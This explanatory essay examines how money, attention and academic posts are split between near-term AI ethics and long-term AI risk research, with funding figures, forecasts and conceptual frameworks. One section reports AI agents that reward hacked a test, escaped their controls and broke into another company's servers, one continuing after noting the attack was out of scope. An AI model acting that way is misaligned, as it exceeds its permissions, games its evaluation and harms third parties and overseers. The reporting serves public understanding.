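# Dividing money, attention and academic posts between present AI harms and long-term AI risk

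## What is being divided, and who divides it?

Work on the moral problems of artificial intelligence (AI) falls roughly into two kinds. Near-term AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms from AI systems already in use or about to be, such as bias, surveillance and loss of privacy. Long-term AI risk research studies catastrophes that more capable AI might cause, above all existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The name has stuck, although many of its researchers now expect the danger within years. Funders, universities, journals and legislators have limited money, attention and academic posts to give, and people have argued since at least 2016 about how to split them between the two.

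Suppose a university has money for one permanent post in the field, and two finalists. One is a scholar of algorithmic discrimination, who studies why the software that some courts use to predict reoffending makes more mistakes against black defendants. The other works on loss of control, studying how advanced AI systems might come to pursue aims their makers never intended and what could stop them. The committee thinks equally well of both, but it cannot split the post between them. Whoever gets the job may still be there in the 2050s.

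### The resources and the people who hand them out

A permanent post is about the slowest of these resources to reallocate. One appointment may last thirty years, whereas a typical research grant lasts three, so a grant funder can correct a bad decision much sooner. Doctoral places fall in between, because the funding ends after a few years but the student usually keeps the specialism developed in that time.

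Researchers differ widely in how much computing power they need. A scholar of discrimination may need almost none, while experiments on the largest models take thousands of specialised chips. Companies own most of those chips, so a company's decision about access can matter more to this sort of research than a grant. Space in journals and at conferences is easier to expand because organisers can add a session or track, though they still have to find competent reviewers.

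Press coverage and legislators' time can shift within a week. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* relays a report by the pollster David Shor that, after a run of alarming AI incidents in the summer of 2026, the salience of AI among American voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, used to struggle to get lawmakers to listen. That month he had a meeting planned with one representative, and by his account about six members of Congress came through the room with questions. This attention may fade as quickly as it came, and Shor still had AI only 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters.

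No single body divides all of these resources. Governments pay for research through their funding agencies, and legislators choose which issues get a hearing. Foundations often work from a declared philosophy. Texas Public Radio's guide *The AI safety debate is confusing* (September 2026) gives the example of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds AI and biosecurity work as causes central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with the resources available. Companies employ many of the researchers and can end a line of work at short notice. Frank and Klincewicz note in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics* that Google dropped its AI ethics board in April 2019 and Microsoft disbanded its Ethics and Society team in March 2023.

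Universities decide on posts, courses and institutes, and individual researchers decide what to work on, though researchers have less freedom than it seems. The philosophers Frank and Klincewicz describe how funding agencies put AI into their calls for applications, and how conferences, job openings and funded doctorates also favour AI. An ethicist who moves into AI also gains a chance of industry collaborations, advisory seats and keynote invitations. Some people change their subject, and others relabel their existing work as AI ethics. On their account, money may therefore go to AI ethics that would have done more good elsewhere, without anyone having bad intentions. Frank and Klincewicz do not measure this effect. These incentives also favour AI in general, so they would help both a candidate who works on present harms and one who works on long-term risk, and hurt a colleague who works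 on something else.

### Opportunity cost, crowding out and marginal value

That colleague matters for opportunity cost, the first of three economic ideas on which much of the dispute depends. The opportunity cost of a hire is the value of the best other use of the money. Whether the post goes to the discrimination scholar or the loss-of-control researcher, the best alternative might have been to hire neither. Frank and Klincewicz think that AI has already taken attention from arguably more important issues such as global poverty, climate change and international conflict. On that view, the best alternative to either appointment could be hiring a climate ethicist.

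Crowding out means that a rise in total resources for one cause lowers the total for another. This is automatic when both compete for a single post, but it need not happen across the world as a whole. For example, a donor might give $10 million to research on loss of control that she would have spent on malaria nets had she never heard of the topic. The opportunity cost of her gift is the nets, and near-term AI ethics loses nothing. Alarm about catastrophe could even increase funding for near-term work, if it led a government to set up a research fund open to every kind of work on AI. Scarcity alone therefore does not show that one field grows at the other's expense, and the claim has to be checked against evidence.

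Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or time, as opposed to the average or the total. If ten researchers have prevented a great deal of harm by taking the most promising problems first, their average is excellent, but an eleventh, left with the harder problems, may add little. A committee therefore needs to know how much one more scholar would add, which depends on more than the size of the danger. That scholar can do more good working on the smaller danger if hardly anyone else does. Returns don't always diminish, though. In a field so small that its members struggle to find reviewers and doctoral supervisors, the next appointment could be worth more than the one before.

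### Two research communities

The finalists would probably have trained in different departments and published in different places. Researchers in near-term AI ethics ask whether a system treats groups of people fairly, who is responsible for the harm when it doesn't, and whether the people it assesses can find out how it reached its result. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces this work to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. The field's main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics and Society).

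Long-term AI risk research, which its practitioners mostly call AI safety or alignment, began with writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their worries into an engineering agenda. The paper covered how to keep a system from doing damage while pursuing its goal or gaming the measure its designers reward, how people can supervise it on tasks too large for them to check, how it can explore safely, and what happens when conditions differ from those of its training. Of the specialised conferences that Roytburg and Miller surveyed, SaTML (Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning) probably comes closest to being the main venue for this work. A newer venue, IASEAI, invites both communities, although its call for papers still tends to put them in separate tracks.

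Safety and ethics researchers would see different problems in a hiring program that marks down women's applications. A safety researcher would tend to say that the designers gave the program the wrong objective, because it learned to imitate past decisions when they wanted good ones. An ethics researcher would point out that the program closely reproduced the firm's own hiring history, and would ask who bought it and whether the applicants had any say. Both would like to see inside the model, and Vox noted in 2022 that better methods for doing this would help both camps.

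Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI ethics or AI safety from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified papers and authors by their keywords, and mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people of the same kind. That is a wide gap, but some of their other results make it look less sharp. Of those authors, 51.0% counted as mixed, which required only one paper with keywords from both sides. Roytburg and Miller also emphasize how few people connect the two groups, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the division between ethics and safety. They also acknowledge that co-authorship cannot show who reads whom.

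### The quarrel, from 2016 to 2026

Crawford and Calo (2016) shaped the dispute with a complaint in *Nature*. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI and came away thinking that fears about the future were distracting researchers from systems already in use in hospitals and courtrooms. This is the distraction claim, that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from present harms, meaning the harms AI systems are causing to people now. Crawford and Calo also pointed out that there was no agreed method for assessing how such systems affect people over time.

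Crawford and Calo cited a ProPublica investigation, which found that risk-scoring software widely used by judges was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. They also cited a model for predicting complications of pneumonia that recommended sending asthma patients home. The hospital had always sent those patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records the model used to learn who needed further care. Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and corporations to invest much more in what they called social-systems analysis, which traces an AI system's effects on everyone it touches, from the system's conception to its regulation. The examples make a strong case for that money, but they do not show that talk of superintelligence was the reason it was missing.

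Relations between AI ethics and alignment researchers got worse. Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team, lost her job in 2020 after she refused to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models. According to TIME, she says Google fired her and Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). By 2022, according to Vox, ethics researchers saw the alignment camp as obsessed with problems that might never arise, while many alignment researchers saw ethics work at the big laboratories as public relations. Vox attributed the hostility to real or perceived scarcity, because people who think attention is running short treat a project they consider misguided as a threat to their own. It contrasted this with climate science, where researchers who study today's heatwaves do not usually denounce those who model future worst cases.

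The quarrel reached the general public in 2023, starting with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The letter cited the paper that had preceded Gebru's departure. She and her co-authors replied through DAIR (2023) that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which they said included the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

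The critics' "none" was too strong, because the letter raised machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs. It also asked for liability rules and for watermarks on synthetic media, and the reply endorsed watermarks. The critics were right about workers and data, which the letter does not address.

Two months later Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention present harms, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address them too. That October the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice issued a joint letter on present and emerging harms, so not everyone on the long-term side accepted that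 work on long-term risk had to compete with work on present harms.

The dispute has always had more than two sides. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) added to the "doomsayers" and "reformers" a third group, the "warriors", who argue from national security and competition with China. It described the whole dispute as a contest over power and the distribution of resources. The warriors' claim on public money is easy to overlook if one thinks only of the two research communities.

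By September 2026 still more groups had joined the argument. In July a swarm of about 1,200 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into the systems of the software company Hugging Face during a test. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts how Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own agents, and how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. The Texas Public Radio guide to the resulting argument separates people who do safety research from the effective altruists who tend to fund it. It also lists accelerationists, a nationalist "tech right", a populist right worried about jobs and child safety, the ethics camp, and a group that treats AI as a "normal" technology. The best-known members of that last group are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Berkman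 Klein Center (2025) summarises them as comparing AI to electricity and rejecting both utopian and dystopian forecasts. Several of these factions have money. According to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, the investor Marc Andreessen and his allies fund political action committees that back pro-AI candidates, and Anthropic leads an effort to match them.

Critics continued to make the distraction claim after the break-ins. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* welcomed lawmakers' new interest in regulation but complained that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do by itself, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do with it. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, went further and denied that the agents had "hacked" anything in the alarming sense. In Higgins's account, OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly, and they followed a logical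 route to an outside server. If the agents escaped human control in a way that better restrictions would not have prevented, the incident supports spending more on control research. If Higgins is right, it mainly supports making companies answer for what they build, which DAIR had asked for in 2023.

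## Is near-term against long-term the right way to state the choice?

The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit well under either "near-term" or "long-term". It has already happened, so it is a present harm, but most of the people who had spent years studying how AI agents might escape human control were long-term risk researchers. Six years earlier, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) had warned in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the two labels could confuse people and fuel conflict because they combine four separate questions.

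### Four questions under two labels

"Near-term" and "long-term" are often defined by different criteria. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote a careers guide by Miles Brundage, which defined near-term issues as those society is dealing with today, and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. The first definition depends on time and the second on how advanced AI is, so an issue that exists now and will get much worse as AI advances fits both.

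"Beyond Near- and Long-Term" (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes four dimensions along which research priorities differ by degree. The first is capabilities, or whether a project deals with today's AI systems or much more advanced ones. The second is impacts, or whether it looks at immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future. The third is certainty, which depends on how well people understand the problem and how much is still speculation. The fourth is extremity, which separates researchers who study effects of every size from those who give priority to the very largest.

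Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity mainly as motives for choosing a project. Open Philanthropy, for instance, wrote that it was more interested, other things being equal, in developments that would affect more people more deeply. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has set foot. Studying the largest effects usually requires more speculation, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect this tension causes much of the split between the two communities.

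The labels can also make people misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether work done now could help.

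Prunkl and Whittlestone plotted research topics on two axes that each ran from near-term to long-term, with AI capabilities on the horizontal axis and impacts on the vertical. The AI Now Institute, which studied the immediate effects of existing systems, was in the bottom left corner. The work of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI spanned the top. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed themselves in the upper left, where they thought too few people worked, on the lasting effects of current or soon-to-come systems. For example, discrimination by today's algorithms might make some inequalities irreversible, and data-hungry applications might permanently change what people expect of privacy.

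A longtermist, someone who thinks improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, might not find those examples persuasive. *[Link and commentary] Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that current systems will have such lasting effects. Its author takes "very long-lasting" to mean at least centuries and perhaps millions of years, and suspects that Prunkl and Whittlestone meant decades, or a century or two. The difference matters for funding. A government planning for the next fifty years has good reason to fund work in the upper left of the plot, but a longtermist donor would first want to know how a privacy norm set in the 2020s could still matter in 2500. It might, for instance if surveillance helped a regime make itself impossible to remove, but someone has to make that case.

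Researchers can also work between the near and long term. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends studying effects five to fifteen years ahead. It cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can't easily predict what a technology will do while it is still easy to change, and by the time they can see its effects it is often too late to change it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* reports a moral objection to this kind of work, that ethicists who assume AI will soon be much more powerful lend credence to the companies' marketing. The objection is a reason to test claims that AI will soon be much more powerful, but researchers who refuse to look ahead will study harm only after it has happened.

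### Five projects and two budget lines

Suppose a foundation has one budget line for near-term AI ethics and one for long-term AI risk, and receives five applications. One plausible way to place them on the four dimensions is this:

| Project | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a hiring tool | Current | Immediate | High | Moderate | Near-term |
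| Study of how surveillance norms become fixed | Current | Decades or longer | Low to medium | Possibly large | Near-term |
| Protection against AI-aided pathogen design | Current and next few years | Possibly soon, possibly permanent | Medium | Very large | Long-term |
| Interpretability research | Current, with later systems in mind | Immediate to distant | Mixed | Small to very large | Long-term |
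| Theory of superintelligent goals | Far beyond current | Date unknown, possibly permanent | Low | Very large | Long-term |

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" fit the hiring audit and the theory of superintelligent goals. They would put the other three applications wholly or partly in the wrong category.

The surveillance study would go to the near-term line, because governments already use the cameras and the software. There it would compete with audits that can show results within a year, and it would probably lose. It would not qualify for the long-term line because it involves no advanced AI. So the area that Prunkl and Whittlestone found neglected is at a disadvantage under both headings.

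The possible death toll from engineered pathogens puts protection against them in the long-term category, but an attacker would not need a superintelligence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites an experiment, published by a drug company in 2022, that tested whether AI made for drug discovery could help design toxic compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. A foundation that reads "long-term" as "not yet urgent" might fund this protection too late.

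Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Roytburg and Miller pair it with the ethics field's work on transparency. If a foundation charges an entire interpretability project to its long-term budget, it will overstate how lopsided its spending is. But it shouldn't automatically split the cost in half either, because a method for detecting deception in a large language model may do nothing for an applicant rejected by a much simpler scoring program.

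The foundation could avoid some of these mistakes by saying in its call for applications which systems and which time span it has in mind. "AI safety" would be too ambiguous as a heading because, as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains, some people use the term for preventing any harm from AI and others only for preventing catastrophes.

### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh argues that the harms these projects address, which have so far been plotted separately, may be connected, and distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, for example when a superintelligent system pursues a goal that requires the resources people need to live. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a trigger it could once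 have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Propaganda tailored to each person has made public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information begin to riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system is powerful enough to cause all this, but each damages a different part of society and makes the other damage harder to repair.

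The idea has precedents in work on long-term risk. In 2002, Bostrom allowed for a slow erosion of human values and thought near-term choices might decide whether it happened, as Kulveit and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). But the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, wrote in 2020 that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be a decisive moment.

If Kasirzadeh is right, a donor who cares only about existential risk should also fund some near-term AI ethics. The surveillance study and work on disinformation or automated trading are good candidates. The strength of this case depends on how likely the accumulative route is, and there is little evidence on that. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive one, but she gives no probability for either and leaves the simulations that might test her account to future work.

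She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) would reserve "existential risk" primarily for extinction, which would exclude a ruined but surviving civilisation.

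Another objection, from Jedlička (2026), *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that increases the danger and leave out how people might resist as things got worse, which could stop it. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely. History gives reason to expect at least some campaigns, strikes and elections to succeed. Jedlička's criticism makes a steady slide into collapse seem less likely, and it also suggests that a funder worried about one should support the people who might resist it.

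Accumulating harms may also receive too little money because they are hard to see. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), such harms can build up through repeated use without any single event clearly breaking a rule, so they get less attention than a dramatic catastrophe. The paper adds, correctly, that low visibility doesn't show that a risk is unimportant, though showing that it is important takes separate evidence.

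Even if one fully accepts that social harms from AI can accumulate into an existential catastrophe, much of the conflict over money remains. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social harm has existential implications. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects 3,000 people does them a serious injustice even if it brings society no closer to collapse. If near-term research could get money only by helping to prevent extinction, an audit of that tool would be among the last projects funded, and most researchers in AI ethics would reject the reasoning behind that ranking.

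The two routes also call for different work. Kasirzadeh wants to address the decisive route with centralised controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, and the accumulative one with a network of bodies that watch different sectors, as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that the gradual loss of livelihoods to AI is hard to tackle at its source because capable AI is largely desirable, so much of the work has to go into managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. That is work for labour economists and welfare agencies more than alignment laboratories. So when Kasirzadeh asks for "equal attention" to the way social harms compound, she is asking for a different division of resources as well as a better theory.

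### A long-term worry that has already come true

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet broke into Hugging Face, looking for a way to pass their hacking test. METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of them took part directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

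This looks like a near-term problem on all four dimensions. The systems existed, the effects were immediate, investigators have documented them in detail, and the damage was limited. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists the break-in as Incident 1604. Yet alignment researchers had been writing about this kind of failure for a decade. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to score well, as a primary cause. It compares the agents to a program from about ten years earlier that was supposed to finish a boat race but learned to circle, collecting the same targets. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had included reward hacking in its research agenda in 2016.

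The foundation's two budget lines don't suit this case, because the harm belongs under near-term ethics while the research most likely to prevent a repeat, on alignment and control, belongs under long-term risk. Higgins's alternative explanation, that OpenAI simply failed to restrict its agents, doesn't solve this problem. The restrictions did fail, but one agent also wrote in its reasoning log that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope", and the attack went on. Better restrictions and better-behaved agents would both have helped.

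OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot". It shows that capable agents can take harmful actions without being told to. But these agents were working with reduced safeguards and trying to cheat on a test, and what they did was far from causing human extinction. The incident is a reason to move some control research into the budget for present harms, but it is much weaker evidence about how to value a theory of superintelligent goals.

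### How far away is the long term?

The word "long-term" suggests there is plenty of time. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which traces the reasoning of people who hold different views on AI risk, finds two speakers who state this premise explicitly. They reason that if the danger is centuries away, action now is unlikely to affect it and later generations will be better placed to deal with it, so present harms should come first. The argument is sensible if the premise is true, but recent forecasts run from 2027 to 2098.

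At the early end of the forecasts, some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). Investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across intellectual work, for the same year. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, which will make the prediction hard to score. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said it was five to ten years away. He admits he uses urgent language partly to make governments and the public take the technology seriously.

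The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when something narrower will arrive, an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its next update, the group compared actual progress with its own earlier scenario and got dates between mid-2027 and early 2028, depending on the pace it assumed. One of the group's forecasters was more cautious, giving a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by 2035. All these figures assume progress is as fast as technically feasible, so regulation could delay the date.

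Other groups expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Lee explains that the panel used a demanding definition, which requires AI to outdo top professionals across non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of a person. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on an AI Impacts survey of 1,580 AI researchers from December 2024. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave a date of 2098. The survey's designers could not fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions.

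These forecasters are not all predicting the same thing, and a company could have its automated coder decades before machines can do every job. Still, there is some reason to give the early dates more weight than they had a few years ago. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Expert forecasters with strong records in geopolitics did worst, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The AI Impacts answers are also almost two years old, and the sample probably included too few researchers from the leading companies. But a good forecast for the next 18 months is weak evidence about 2050, and nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of AGI itself.

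Whether research on long-term AI risk needs quick grants or permanent posts depends on which forecast is right. A three-year grant that starts in January 2027 will end in January 2030, by which time even the cautious AI Futures author thinks an automated coder will more likely than not exist. If so, research on controlling advanced AI needs quick grants and access to computing power, because a permanent post would deliver much of its value too late. A surveillance scholar, whose subject is supposedly near-term, might make better use of a thirty-year post. But if AGI comes around 2050, a university can reasonably appoint someone to spend a career on loss of control.

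### The competition that remains

Placing the candidates on four dimensions still leaves the university with two finalists for one post. The committee could hire an interpretability researcher whose methods serve both fields, as advocates of joint work might suggest, but the university would then have no specialist in court software or loss of control.

The committee members might agree on where each candidate belongs on all four dimensions and still disagree about whom to appoint. One may think a small chance of an enormous loss outweighs a smaller but certain harm, and another may think duties to living people come before duties to future ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme helps them find out which of these issues they are arguing about.

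The labels "near-term" and "long-term" obscure competition for money within each category. At a foundation that budgets by these labels, the surveillance study competes most closely with the hiring audit, because both draw on the same budget line. The theory of superintelligent goals likewise competes with interpretability research and protection against pathogens. If the foundation doubled its long-term budget without saying what it wanted, it could spend the entire increase on theory and none on defences against pathogens.

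## How are money, university posts and papers divided now?

Coefficient Giving, probably the largest private funder of long-term AI risk research, doubled its long-term budget between 2024 and 2025. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the 2026 total should pass $1 billion. Ten American foundations, whose AI grants go mainly to work on present harms and on how people live with the technology, have promised $500 million over five years. Figures like these are easy to compare badly, and the best-known attempt had this problem.

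### The comparison from 2023

In 2023 the columnist Parmy Olson argued that groups working on present harms got a fraction of the money that went to groups studying existential risk. Her Bloomberg column, which Moneycontrol republished, put the AI Now Institute's annual budget at under $1 million. European Digital Rights, Europe's largest network of digital rights groups, had about $2.2 million a year. She compared these budgets with a $25 million grant programme the Future of Life Institute had announced in 2021, with money from the cryptocurrency magnate Vitalik Buterin. Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety and $11.4 million to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

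These amounts are hard to compare directly. An annual budget is what a group spends in a year on its own staff and rent, whereas the Future of Life Institute meant to give its $25 million to other people. The Berkeley grant covered five years, so it came to about $2.3 million a year, roughly the annual budget of European Digital Rights.

Olson had better evidence in a Washington Post report that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into efforts against "rogue AI". That was a running total, not a yearly figure, but she found no funder of near-term ethics on anything close to that scale. She was probably right about which side had more money. We can't tell from her numbers how much more, so they can't serve as a baseline for judging whether the gap has widened.

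### What the large funders give now

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2024. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will get $68 million over three years.

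The 2026 total counts commitments, so it includes two of those grants in full, although Redwood will spend some of its money in 2027 or later and Epoch will still be spending in 2029. The field will therefore spend less than $1 billion of Coefficient's money this year. However, the total leaves out biosecurity, to which Coefficient has committed more than $150 million so far in 2026, up from $65 million in 2025. A foundation that regards protection against AI-aided pathogens as part of AI risk would include some of that money.

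Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the increase. Its staff think transformative AI could arrive within a few years. They also expect other donors to bring in a lot of new money, which organisations will use better if they have already had time to grow. They write that staff time is now the main limit on what they can do, and they still expect to turn down good proposals.

Outsiders would have trouble checking these totals. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, counts only the grants that Coefficient Giving publishes, and its author does not know how much the unpublished ones add up to. The bulletin also lists much smaller sources, including a fund that has given individuals and new projects grants of $5,000 to $200,000. Coefficient no longer depends on a single donor. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that it directed over $200 million that year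 from donors other than Good Ventures, its original backer, though this covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

The ten foundations on the other side, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, call their coalition Humanity AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced the five-year pledge in October 2025 and named five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The members make grants from their own budgets in one or more of these areas and pay into a shared fund.

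The shared fund is small so far. Its first round came to $8 million, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten organisations got $500,000 each, including AI Now and Gebru's institute, DAIR. Another $3 million went to a project led by the research group Data & Society to hold discussions in public libraries about how communities can influence AI. AI Now's grant is more than half of what it ran on in 2023, but Resolution's grant is 320 times as large as AI Now's.

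The remaining $10 million is for an open call. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited American nonprofits to apply with community-led projects in education, labour, or the arts and humanities. A union that wants a say over software at work would be a natural applicant, but a university laboratory that measures racial bias in medical software might find it harder to qualify.

Near-term AI ethics will not get all of the $500 million either. The first grants also went to the Council on Foreign Relations, a centre that trains journalists to report on AI, and a group that reimagines collective memory through art and technology. Only some of these recipients study or campaign against harms from AI. But the total excludes any money that foundations outside the coalition spend on such work.

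Humanity AI's five-year pledge averages about $100 million a year, while Coefficient's commitments for 2026 exceed $1 billion. The ratio of roughly ten to one is imprecise because it compares one funder's commitments in an exceptional year with the yearly average of a pledge by ten funders. There is little doubt that Coefficient gives more, though, since its planned increase from 2025 to 2026, about $650 million, is larger than Humanity AI's entire pledge.

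Coefficient also pays for some work on AI's nearer-term effects. In June 2026 it offered $10–30 million for research and policy on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's notice *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Even the top of that range is about 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

### A $167 billion charity

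The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could outspend all of these funders. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing, which valued its stake in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. No other American charity has assets of that size. In 2025 the foundation gave away about $41 million, or 0.025% of the stake. Almost all of its wealth is in OpenAI shares and rights to more of them, so the $167 billion is a poor guide to what it can spend in any one year.

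Hardly any of the 2025 money went to either side of the dispute. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million of it went to 208 community organisations across the United States. In October 2026 the foundation gave another $50 million to 163 nonprofits. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says these nonprofits are exploring how AI can help people get essential services and support local arts and journalism. Such grants may well help people, but they mostly pay for trying out uses of AI. Counting them as near-term ethics would add tens of millions of dollars to that side's total, even though none of the money pays for audits.

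The foundation's giving has since grown quickly. In March 2026, it promised at least $1 billion over the following year as an early part of a $25 billion commitment, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. By December, it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the tax filing.

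That billion is about as much as Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, but a good part of it has nothing to do with AI's dangers. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets that could speed up the search for new treatments. Another part is for jobs and the economy, which overlaps with near-term concerns.

The OpenAI Foundation programme closest to long-term risk is called "AI resilience". It pays for defences against biological threats and for making AI models safer, which the foundation says includes independent testing, industry standards and basic research. But the foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* also includes people who lose their careers and young people whom AI systems may harm. OpenAI's early staff thought that a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but the foundation now calls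 alignment "only one part of the puzzle". The whole billion can't be counted on either side until somebody sorts the grants one by one.

| Funder | Amount | Period | Kind of figure | What it covers | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
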